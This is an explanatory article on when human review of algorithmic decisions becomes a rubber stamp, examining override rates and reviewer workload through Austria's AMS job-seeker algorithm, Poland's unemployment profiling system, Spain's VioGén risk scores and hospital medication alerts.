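# When human review of algorithmic decisions becomes a rubber stamp: second opinions, workload and what reviewers change

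## What is a second-opinion safeguard, and when is it a rubber stamp?

Human review of algorithmic decisions means that a person checks what a computer system proposes, and accepts or changes it, before it affects anyone. Judges review risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, child welfare workers review scores for families reported to them, and employment office staff review estimates of how soon a client will find work. Many governments treat human review as a condition for using algorithms in decisions that seriously affect people's lives. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require it or give guidance on it.

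When a person reviews an algorithm's output, organisations sometimes call the algorithm a second opinion, meaning advice that the person weighs and can reject. Austria's employment service used the phrase for a system that sorts job seekers. People who hear it will expect someone to catch the system's mistakes. Whether anyone does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between offices.

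### A score on the caseworker's screen

Most public employment services use some form of *profiling*, which sorts job seekers by their predicted chance of finding work or how long they are expected to be out of work. *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* reports that 78% of employment services had a profiling tool in a 2023 questionnaire by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Some tools apply fixed rules, such as an age limit. In statistical profiling, a model instead learns from the records of past job seekers which characteristics went with finding a job, then estimates each new client's probability of finding one.

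The OECD's *OTT2* (2026) explains that counsellors in Estonia used to profile clients by hand on roughly 45 indicators, from work history to health, and have had a machine-learning tool to help them since 2020. A sample screen in an OECD presentation (2021) shows a 36% probability of moving into employment, labelled "very low", an 18% probability of returning to unemployment, and the main factors behind the assessment.

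Suppose a caseworker is meeting a client who is 52 and has been out of work for seven months. The system proposes the category "far from the labour market", which would put him on a long programme of intensive counselling. The caseworker must either confirm the category or pick another. The client then mentions that a former employer has promised to take him back in the spring, a fact that no register contains.

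The system in this office is *decision support*, which means that it proposes a score, category or action, and a person, the *reviewer*, receives that output and keeps the formal power to decide. Here the reviewer is the caseworker. Judges and doctors can also be reviewers, as can software developers who oversee AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about that work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's proposal, such as when the caseworker picks another category, and the *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases that end in one. A reviewer's *caseload* is the number of cases they are responsible for in a given period. In Greece, employment counsellors had an average of 665 clients each in May 2024, according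 to the OECD.

Because the category cannot take effect until the caseworker acts, the office has a *human in the loop*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the term to any approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation, including by labelling data. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for people who approve each decision. It describes a person who monitors and steps in on exceptions as "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance as "over the loop". The narrower sense of "in the loop" fits the caseworker.

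A caseworker who confirms a category approves both a prediction and the thresholds used to classify it. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes a Swedish system in which a model estimated the probability that a client would find a job within six months. The system then applied thresholds to that probability and the time the client had already been unemployed, and classed the client as too near to the job market for a support programme, suitable for it, or too far away. Political and administrative decisions, including decisions about available resources, determined the thresholds, which changed from time to time. The Flemish service puts clients with less than a 35% chance of work within six months in its top-priority "red" group, so a client at 36% would fall just outside it. (The Estonian "very low" may rest on a different time span, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)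 A reviewer who sees only the category cannot tell a clear case from one that is a single point past a threshold.

### Whose opinion comes first?

A *second opinion*, in the strict sense, is an output that reviewers weigh against a judgement they have already formed. A *first opinion* is an output that reviewers start from, so departing from it, rather than accepting it, takes time and reasons. The same software can provide either. Two tests distinguish them, one about timing and one about justification.

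The timing test is whether the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the algorithm's output. Radiologists have names for the possible arrangements, because they have long worked with software that marks suspicious spots on scans. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, defines three. With a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan before switching on the software's output. A "concurrent reader" shows its results while the radiologist is still reading. With a "first reader", the radiologist checks only what the software found. *Bladder Cancer Treatment Response Assessment in CT using Radiomics with Deep-Learning* explains that in the second-reader order the clinician judges "without being influenced by the computer" and may then reconsider. Some software is certified for use "as a second opinion". For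 the chest X-ray tool in *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, this means that physicians first read the image without it.

By that standard the caseworker's screen shows a first opinion. The score was there before the client sat down.

Two psychological tendencies explain why the order could matter. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull a later judgement towards it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists causes of automation bias, including missing the cues that signal an error and thinking the system's judgement is better than one's own. Anchoring might lead the caseworker to shade an estimate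 towards 36%, while automation bias would lead the caseworker to confirm the category even after hearing about the job in the spring.

The justification test concerns which choice the reviewer has to defend. For example, confirming might take one click, while changing the category opens a text box and sends the case to a supervisor. Green notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This extra step may discourage careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes the algorithm's answer the default. Sweden's employment service moved toward such a default by instructing caseworkers to primarily follow the automated recommendation. The letter to the client had a caseworker's signature, but a template generated the reasons in it, which caseworkers were told not to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an even-handed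 rule that requires a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement.

An output can pass the timing test for a second opinion and fail the justification test, or the reverse. If a doctor reads the scan first but the hospital requires a written defence of every departure from the software, the output is a second opinion by timing but a first opinion by justification. If a caseworker sees the score early but can choose any category with the same single click, the score is a first opinion by timing but a second opinion by justification. Failing either test makes it doubtful that the output is a second opinion, and an output that comes first and also sets the default is a first opinion.

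A reviewer can start from the algorithm's answer and still examine it carefully. A *rubber stamp* is a review that is formally complete but would have approved almost any output. Suppose a fault swapped two clients' scores this morning. A caseworker who confirms both without noticing is rubber-stamping, and was probably doing so yesterday as well, when every approval happened to be correct. A long run of approvals therefore proves little about whether the review is a rubber stamp. One has to know what the reviewer would have done with a bad output. To find out, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests planting simulated anomalies and measuring how operators respond (*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, 2026).

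Other writers use different names for much the same thing. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for large language model applications, contrasts "ceremonial" sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to intervene. This wording places the fault in the arrangement as much as in the reviewer, which seems right, since a conscientious caseworker with four minutes per client may have no real alternative to confirming.

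### Does review "work"?

People who ask this tend to run three questions together, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

Does the reviewer ever change the output? A count of overrides settles it.

Finding out whether having a reviewer changes final decisions requires comparing them with what would have happened to the same cases without review. Counting overrides gives the same answer if every output would otherwise have taken effect unchanged and every override sticks, but often neither condition holds. A supervisor may reverse the caseworker's change, or the old and new categories may lead to the same course because only one course has places left. A caseworker can also change a decision without an override, by correcting an out-of-date education record before the model runs.

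To tell whether the changed decisions are better, someone has to compare how things turned out with how they would have turned out without the changes.

A small invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie. An algorithm sorts 100 clients into two categories and gets 80 right. The caseworker overrides 15 of the 100. Five of those overrides fix a mistake, and ten spoil an answer that was correct. The number of correct decisions after review is

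$$80 + 5 - 10 = 75.$$

This caseworker is not a rubber stamp, since 15 of the 100 people get a different decision because of the review. But the decisions are worse overall, because the overrides correct five of the algorithm's mistakes and make ten correct answers wrong. The caseworker is not simply incompetent, since 15 random overrides would have caught only three of the 20 mistakes on average. With two categories, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides land on errors, and that gets harder as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm had been right in 95 of the 100 cases, the same number of overrides could at best have corrected five mistakes and made ten correct answers wrong.

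Anyone who says that review makes decisions better has to state the measure, because accuracy may be the wrong one. If the five corrections kept people from losing a year of support, and the ten spoiled answers each led to an hour of needless counselling, the caseworker did well despite lowering accuracy.

The example also shows why an override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Both a rubber stamp and a careful reviewer of an excellent algorithm produce a low rate. Conversely, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and asks for qualitative review of cases alongside the figures. The EDPS checklist includes override frequency as something to measure, but also says that a system needing frequent intervention to function correctly should not be in production.

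Definitions differ on whether human review must improve decisions to count as meaningful. *Meaningful human involvement*, as a legal idea, requires that a person be able to change the result and actually assess the case. EU guidelines, quoted in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, say that organisations cannot avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement". The caseworker with 15 overrides could meet that legal standard and still leave clients worse off. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, sets a stricter standard and counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions.

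Improvement is difficult to measure because the decision can make it impossible to observe the outcome that would show whether it was right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for bail. A judge who demands cash bail never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble after release without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and the employment office has it too. Once the client is on the long programme, nobody can observe how he would have fared without it.

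Their framework compares three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human who sees the algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. In a given case, $A$ is the recommendation, $D(0)$ is the decision the reviewer would make without seeing it, and $D(1)$ is the decision the reviewer would make after seeing it. The reviewer overrides the algorithm when $D(1) \neq A$ and is swayed by it when $D(1) \neq D(0)$. Nobody can observe both $D(0)$ and $D(1)$ for the same case, so the cleanest studies randomly assign which cases come with a recommendation and compare the two groups. Random assignment also lets researchers estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the recommendation, even though each error rate remains unknown.

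### Safeguard, formality or nuisance

Some people think human review is a real safeguard because people and algorithms have different strengths. A model treats like cases alike, while a caseworker can learn details the model lacks, such as a job in the spring. They therefore expect the two together to do better than either alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of child protection, describes the two as complementary.

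Others hold that review is mostly a formality that lends legitimacy. Green argues that it gives a false sense of security and shifts blame for an algorithm's failures from the agency's leaders to frontline staff. Focusing on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI takes over the analysis and so erodes the oversight meant to contain it.

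The remaining view is that people overrule good algorithms too often. Its proponents point to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. On this view, an agency that buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to correct it, should expect to lose some of that extra accuracy.

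The two critical views, that reviewers hardly ever disagree with the algorithm and that they disagree too much, would call for opposite remedies. But they could both be true of different offices, or of a single caseworker who accepts the algorithm's output for forty clients in a morning with little scrutiny and then overrules it for the next client for a bad reason.

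## Why did the makers of Austria's job-seeker algorithm warn that it could become the first opinion?

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced a profiling system that would sort its clients into three groups by their chances of finding work. Most Austrians came to know it as the "AMS algorithm", though AMS called it AMAS, roughly "labour market opportunities assistance system". Synthesis Forschung, a research company in Vienna, built the statistical model. By May 2019 Synthesis was calling the output a "second opinion" for AMS's advisers and warning against letting it become the "first opinion". The danger came mostly from the conditions in which advisers would use the model. AMS wanted them to question and correct the scores, but it also expected the system to make the service more efficient.

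### From a client's record to a group

Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the project to about 2015, when unemployment was rising and the budget for labour market programmes was not keeping pace. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, set out the method for Synthesis. The inputs, all from AMS's own data warehouse, were gender, age band, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, the previous four years of work and unemployment, and the state of the local labour market. The categories were coarse, and occupation, for instance, had only two values, production and services. Care duties counted only for women, because AMS had found they did not affect men's chances.

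The model estimated each client's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their chance of getting at least 180 days in the next 24 months. Clients with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

Both probabilities came from logistic regression, which adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the sum $s$ into a probability:

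$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Synthesis published one of these equations, for short-term chances at the start of a spell of unemployment. It starts at 0.10, which gives a 52% chance for an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service job, a steady work history and the best type of local labour market. A completed apprenticeship adds 0.28, which raises his chance to 59%. Being 50 or older subtracts 0.70, a health impairment 0.67, and being a woman 0.14.

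Past unemployment can raise the score. Someone who was registered as unemployed in at least three of the previous four years gains 1.98, presumably because many such people are seasonal workers whose employers rehire them. Under the same equation, an Austrian with no registered unemployment in those four years cannot score above 63%. A 28-year-old electrician who has just lost his first job would therefore be placed in the middle group, even in the best region, although his adviser might expect him to be working again within weeks.

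The algorithm used 96 equations in all, covering the two time spans, 12 points in a spell of unemployment, and four populations that differed in how complete their records were. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the others, AMS (2019) replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500.

AMS also applied some rules on top of the model. It placed everyone under 18 in the middle group, kept people under 25 out of the low group, and moved anyone with a firm job offer into the high group. The client in the earlier example, whose former employer had promised to take him back in the spring, might have changed groups without any override, because his adviser would have recorded the offer and the next monthly update would have included it.

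| Group | Rule | Share of cases at the start | Forecasts that proved right | Planned support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | 32% | 80% | Light counselling, no long programmes |
| Middle | Everyone else | 64% | No figure | More intensive counselling and the main share of resources |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | 4% | 85% | Offer of an outside counselling service |

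The shares and hit rates are for 440,000 cases with complete records, and the 64% is the remainder after subtracting the other two groups. The low group's share rose quickly the longer clients stayed registered, reaching 45% of those still registered after a year and 65% after two.

Whether the low group would have received less help depends on how help is measured. In its 2019 reply to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*, AMS promised that the outside providers would counsel people at least twice as intensively as its own offices. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, point out that AMS thought expensive programmes did little for this group and designed the alternative to need fewer resources. Both accounts can be true if these clients were to get more counselling and less training.

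### What the hit rates left for an adviser to catch

The hit rates partly reflect where AMS set the thresholds. If a model's probabilities are about right, a group that contains only people with a predicted chance above 66% will have at least 66% successes, and a group that contains only people below 25% will have at least 75% failures. AMS told the ombud that it had set the thresholds to reach the accuracy it reported. It also argued that it makes no forecast for the middle group and so cannot be wrong about it, but this leaves most clients without any accuracy figure. As Allhutter and colleagues object, precision (the share of a group's members who turn out to belong there) does not account for the people whom the model wrongly left out of the group.

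A client wrongly placed in the low group could miss out on a training place. Of the 440,000 cases, about 17,600 fell below the 25% line, and in roughly 2,600 of those the person found six months' work within two years. An adviser correcting the system would have had to spot these cases. Picking at random from the low group would find one about one time in seven, so the adviser needed information that the model didn't have.

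AMS acknowledged that the model had no data on motivation, informal skills or personal contacts. Two clients with the same combination of characteristics always got the same score, however different they seemed in person. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, states that the system does not assess the individual; it calculates how people with similar records fared in the past. This is a good reason to want a second opinion in the strict sense.

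### Where the two phrases came from

The 2018 method paper doesn't explain what an adviser should do with a score, or how to handle a client who misses a threshold by one point. Allhutter and colleagues, who analysed eight key documents from the project, found that this guidance came only after public bodies started asking questions. Austria's Ombudsman Board examined the system, and the equal-treatment ombud sent AMS 20 questions. In May 2019 the three Synthesis researchers who wrote the method paper published a companion paper on the algorithm's "social compatibility". In it, they described the output as a "second opinion" and warned against turning it into the "first opinion".

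AMS adopted the phrase "second opinion". In its August 2019 letter to epicenter.works, it called the score a "zweite Meinung" and said that advisers should compare it with their own impression of the client. It used the phrase again in *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 script for answering clients' questions, and in training slides in March 2020. The script also had advisers assure clients that the adviser's assessment always counted for more than the computer's.

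Allhutter and colleagues argue that the wording also helped AMS keep the system outside legal limits on fully automated decisions, since officially a person always decided.

The paper quotes only two words of the "first opinion" warning and reports it straight after a passage on heavy workloads and short appointments. The explanation of why the score might become the first opinion is therefore at least as much the paper's as Synthesis's.

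### More to do in the same appointment

The makers begin their argument with the new tasks AMS gave advisers in their appointments with clients. Advisers had to tell clients which group the computer had put them in and which factors had weighed most. They then had to discuss with the client whether the result was right, taking into account anything the model had missed. Advisers who disagreed with the result also had to tell the client why.

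Austria's Court of Auditors described the algorithm as a project to increase efficiency, and the labour ministry expected "potential savings regarding personnel and resources". Allhutter and colleagues conclude that advisers would be torn between following the score to work faster and taking the time to examine it. This conflict is hard to avoid because, within a single appointment, the score saves time only to the extent that the adviser relies on it. An adviser who forms an independent view before comparing it with the score does more work than before the algorithm was introduced.

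Explaining the score would have been difficult even with time to spare. The system showed advisers a short text naming characteristics that stood out in the client's case. Under the script, the adviser presents the top two as the criteria that most influenced the result, but according to Marte-Huainigg's slides, these characteristics are *not* the cause of the classification. About 30% of clients would have had no such text because their records were incomplete. They included recent migrants and people with patchy work histories, whose data an adviser would have had particular reason to doubt.

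The slides also give enough detail to apply the previous section's two tests, timing and justification, to the planned system. On timing, the score normally entered a new client's record the day after the case opened, so it would already have been there at most appointments. Neither the slides nor the script includes a step for advisers to write down their own estimate before looking at the score, though an adviser could still have done so unprompted.

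The software had a separate field in which advisers could change a client's group and give their reasons. This was a light requirement, and AMS deserves some credit for building it in. But Marte-Huainigg also notes that the 2020 performance targets used only the computer's categories. The target for effective training, for example, covered only the middle group. If an adviser moved a client from the low group to the middle group and a course then led to a job, the office would apparently have got no credit under that target.

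Advisers did not always have the last word, despite the assurance in the script. The slides list two exceptions. Advisers could not change a group that followed from one of AMS's own rules, such as the one on job offers. They also had to yield if a "perspectives check", an assessment by an outside provider, reached a different conclusion. Neither exception gave the decision to the model, but an old job offer that nobody had deleted could put a client in the high group, and the adviser would have had to correct the record and wait for the next update.

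### The employment service's case

AMS made the serious point to its critics that advisers already have to guess at people's chances when deciding who gets a course. Advisers base those guesses on the clients they happen to remember, whereas the model used about 1.2 million cases a year. The training slides mention past complaints to AMS about arbitrary advisers, pointless courses and the wrong people in subsidised jobs. A monthly score could also alert an adviser early enough to help a client whose prospects were slipping.

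AMS could also gain efficiency without rushing appointments. It reasoned that long programmes tend to prolong unemployment for people who would soon have found work anyway, so it could save money by not offering them such programmes. Outside providers would take on much of the counselling for the low group, which would free advisers to see middle-group clients more often. This seems to me the best answer to the charge that the system's two aims contradicted each other, but it is only a partial one, because the gains depended on the groups staying roughly as the computer had drawn them. If advisers had moved many people out of the low group, they would have lost much of the time this freed.

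AMS also defended the use of age, health and gender. It gave the example of a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness and can no longer practise his profession. Telling him that his chances were high would be absurd, it argued, and he would not feel that AMS was taking him seriously. In the published equation, age and illness together would take such a man from 53% to 22%, assuming steady past employment, a service occupation and the best type of region. For women, a lower score often meant more support. At the start of unemployment 21% of women were in the high group, against 39% of men, and so more of them fell into the well-funded middle. (Slightly more were in the low group too, 5% against 3%.)

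According to the Ombudsman Board's report, which Allhutter and colleagues quote, AMS claimed that advisers' assessments had turned out "rather more negative than calculated by the software". If that is right, the score could have helped some clients whose chances a tired or pessimistic adviser had underestimated. An adviser who gave a client a 20% chance of lasting work, and then saw 40% on the screen, would have had a reason to reconsider.

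But a gap between two forecasts does not show which one is better. To find out, AMS would have had to record both and then check who found work. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that advisers may have been more cautious, preferring to assume that a client was vulnerable. AMS told epicenter.works that the algorithm combined with an adviser's review "certainly" gave the best results, but supplied no figures for advisers alone or for the two together. Its comparison with other countries is not much better supported. AMS told the weekly Jungle World that its 85% hit rate was the highest of any algorithm used by an EU employment service. Allhutter and colleagues had already warned that an OECD comparison of such systems listed accuracy (the share of all clients whom a model classifies correctly), while the Austrian figure may have been precision instead.

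### A warning that nobody tested

The pilot, which began in late 2018, offers very little evidence of how advisers actually behaved. In April 2019 AMS told the ombud that it had so far only analysed and categorised people, and had not yet "treated" anyone on the basis of the model. The AMS letters, slides and script don't show how often advisers changed a person's group or whether those changes were right. The remark about pessimistic advisers is the closest thing to a result.

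AMS planned to launch the system on 1 July 2020, then postponed the launch to 2021. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, whose researchers had studied the system, reported that a ruling by the data protection authority had stopped it. While the case was in the courts, the government told the Austrian Parliament that it could not say whether or when AMAS would come into use, or whether the pandemic meant the model had to be reprogrammed. Mandatory nationwide use never began, so neither Synthesis's warning nor AMS's confidence in its advisers was tested at scale in Austria. Allhutter and colleagues, who were working from documents, had to take their evidence of rubber-stamping from a Polish system whose classifications counsellors hardly ever changed.

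AMS stayed interested in the technology and commissioned Griesbacher, Niederl and colleagues (2023) to report on AI in counselling, in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz im Beratungsprozess von arbeitssuchenden Menschen*. Thomas Zenkl, a sociologist at the University of Graz who was on that team, later published his own study, based on face-to-face interviews with 23 Austrian counsellors. *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* (Zenkl, 2025) examines how they imagined future AI in their work. The counsellors had too little time for clients and saw their job turning from supporting people into administering systems. Even so, they did not simply reject AI. They pictured tools that would fit their needs and give them back the time and discretion that earlier software had taken away, an attitude Zenkl calls "taming".

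These hopes are about future systems, so they cannot show whether a counsellor would have overruled an AMAS score. They do suggest that the shortage of time that made a "first opinion" likely still existed years after the launch failed, and that counsellors hoped more software would relieve it.

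## How often do reviewers overrule the algorithm in practice?

Austria shelved its system for sorting job seekers, but Poland used a similar one nationwide from 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019. Its roughly 340 local employment offices assigned each job seeker one of three "profiles" with the help of a score, and a counsellor had the final say. In the first half-year, counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles. Police in Spain, who review risk scores for victims of domestic violence, have changed about 5%. Doctors, by contrast, dismiss many hospital medication alerts.

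An override rate indicates the maximum number of errors reviewers could have corrected by overruling the algorithm, but it is a much poorer guide to how carefully they reviewed its decisions. In Poland, the rate also didn't include part of what counsellors did, because they could influence the score before the software calculated it.

### How the Polish system scored job seekers

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the office's records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The counsellor completed the other 16 during an interview by ticking options on a list. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list in case clients gave false answers to get services they were not entitled to. Clients therefore heard what sounded like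 open questions and never saw which answers the counsellor ticked.

Each answer carried points, which the software added up on two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work. A higher total was supposed to mean that a client was harder to place in a job. The ministry kept the points secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won access to them in court. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) then analysed the formula in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). Being over 50 added five points to a client's distance from the labour market, two years or more without work added six, and speaking no foreign language added seven.

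Those weights look odd because the designers adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers on a scale go together. They did not base the weights on how much each characteristic affects a person's chance of finding work. They also decided in advance what share of clients each profile should hold, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, and drew the boundaries to fit. Austria's model predicted whether a client would find work, which the employment service could later check. The Polish formula measured "employment potential", which nobody can observe, so the ministry had no record of when a profile was wrong.

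The profile determined what help a client could get. Profile I was for people close to finding work, who mostly got job offers. Clients in profile II could apply for the full range of training, internships and subsidised work. Those in profile III, about a third of all clients, could use only special programmes or outsourced services, and few offices offered either. Moving someone from profile III to profile II could therefore give them access to most of the help the office offered. Clients had no procedure for appealing against their profile, so correcting a mistake was largely up to the counsellor.

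### Fewer than one profile in a hundred

The 0.58% figure comes from ministry data on the system's first months. Jędrzej Niklas, who studies how public administrations use data, gives it as "just under 1 in 100" in *Poland*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. This rate can't be applied to all five years, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which also drew on ministry evaluations from 2015 and 2016, puts the share below 4%.

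Counsellors varied widely around this average. About half of them never changed a profile in the first half-year, and in almost a third of offices nobody did. If the other half saw similar numbers of clients, they changed only a little over 1% of their profiles.

The ministry took the low rate of corrections as a good sign. In its statistical reports, it judged that the tool worked because it assigned profiles without provoking mass opposition from staff, and it proposed relying on counsellors' intuition to identify misclassified clients. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues point out that this substituted staff acceptance for a proper test of whether the formula measured what it was supposed to. The ministry's analysts also knew that counsellors were avoiding corrections. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage more corrections, partly by adding a list of ready-made reasons for counsellors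 to select, which suggests it was not confident that they already corrected every profile they thought was wrong.

In a later survey, in 2019, the same researchers asked one member of staff in each of 190 offices what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Only 18% always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did about half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. So a third of respondents usually or always let a profile stand when they thought it was wrong. Automation bias cannot explain why they approved these profiles, because they had looked at the result and disagreed with it.

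### Why counsellors let profiles stand

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on human oversight has focused on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish system groups the influences on counsellors under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier Polish research contains examples of each.

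The ministry wanted offices across the country to classify people in the same way, but it also gave every counsellor the power to depart from the classification. Its handbook said a change might be appropriate when a client's attitude did not match their answers. This encouraged counsellors to use overrides against clients they suspected of gaming the interview, and gave less encouragement to counsellors who had learned something that the questionnaire left out.

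To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded all such changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one reason for the low rate of changes, since writing the justification took time and the ministry could inspect it.

The profile appeared only after the interview, so it could have served as a second opinion, but requiring reviewers to justify disagreeing with it made it, in effect, a first opinion. The Polish figures suggest that having reviewers judge first does not protect their judgement if they must then defend every departure from the computer's answer.

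Interviews were also often too short for a counsellor to form much of a view. In 2014 offices had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and one short-staffed office reported 60 to 70 interviews a day at about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to complete. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. Niklas reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In many local offices counsellors in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they used the profile as one part of a wider assessment.

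Professionalism covers counsellors' ideas about what their job is and whom they should help. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that profile III was a big advantage, because she no longer had to spend long appointments on people who were not interested in work or were too ill for it: "I have time for these people who I can help." A counsellor who sees profile III this way has little reason to move a client out of it, even when she has time to. The bonus system also encouraged counsellors to leave clients there, since offices with better job placement results received extra money that they could share among staff.

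None of this research compared otherwise similar offices with and without a given influence, such as the green warning, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, each one lowered the override rate.

### Police scores in Spain and alerts in hospitals

In Spain, police use VioGén, a system the interior ministry launched in 2007, to assess the danger to women who report abuse. A score that is too low can lead to a woman's death. Officers ask her a set of questions, and the software assigns a risk level, from none to extreme, which determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, although they could raise it by hand if they thought the danger was greater.

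The same 95% appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a foundation that examines algorithms, and in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report in which officials gave the figure. These should not be counted as three separate measurements, because at least some of them may go back to the 2014 study. None describes the current system. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) describes the replacement, VioGén 2, as a newly designed platform with a new protocol for officers.

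A rate of 5% is still almost nine times Poland's early rate, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the higher stakes. If officers only ever raised scores, their overrides could have corrected only scores that were too low. Such mistakes mattered, since a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén found that 55 of the women had a score of negligible or low risk, according to The Star. The review covered only women who had been killed, so it can't show how often low scores were wrong. Interior ministry figures come closer, with about 14% of women rated at low risk reporting further harm. That still isn't an error rate, because some women correctly rated at low risk will be harmed, and the police response may have prevented some attacks.

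Clinicians, by contrast, dismiss many hospital medication alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts badly with another drug. The alert is a second opinion because it appears after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Accepting it means cancelling the order and thinking of an alternative, so the easy option is often to keep the doctor's choice rather than the computer's answer, as it was in Poland.

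The two kinds of rate also have different denominators. The Polish software proposed a profile for every client, including those on whom the counsellor and the formula agreed. Prescribing software interrupts only when it detects a problem. If doctors write 1,000 prescriptions and dismiss 54 of the 60 alerts these trigger, their override rate is 90% of alerts but only 5.4% of prescriptions, about the same as the Spanish police's rate. Anyone comparing rates needs to know which of the two a hospital has reported.

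A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are thinking for themselves, either. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is no more careful than a caseworker who rubber-stamps every recommendation.

### The most that overrides can correct

Each override can correct at most one error. If $r$ is the override rate and $e$ is the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, then

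$$\text{share of errors corrected by overrides} \leq \frac{r}{e}.$$

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 150 wrong, and reviewers override ten of its decisions. At best, all ten overrides correct errors, which fixes 6.7% of the errors and leaves 140. If the reviewers picked the ten cases at random, they would correct one or two errors on average, leave about 148 uncorrected, and change eight or nine correct decisions to wrong ones.

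The bound is useful because you can calculate it without knowing which cases the reviewers changed or how well they chose them. The table applies it to the Polish and Spanish rates. Nobody has measured either system's error rate in this sense, so the last two columns use assumed error rates.

| System | Source of the rate | Override rate | Most errors corrected if 10% of outputs are wrong | Most errors corrected if 20% are wrong |
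|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiles, first half-year | Ministry data, 2014 | 0.58% | 6% | 3% |
| Polish profiles, with later data | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022 | Below 4% | Below 40% | Below 20% |
| VioGén before the 2025 overhaul | 2014 study; officials in 2024 | About 5% | About 50% | About 25% |

In the early Polish system, overrides could have corrected half of the formula's errors only if it was wrong about no more than 1.16% of clients. Few prediction tools in this field come close to that accuracy. Austria's model, for example, was wrong about 15% to 20% of the people in the two groups for which it made a forecast.

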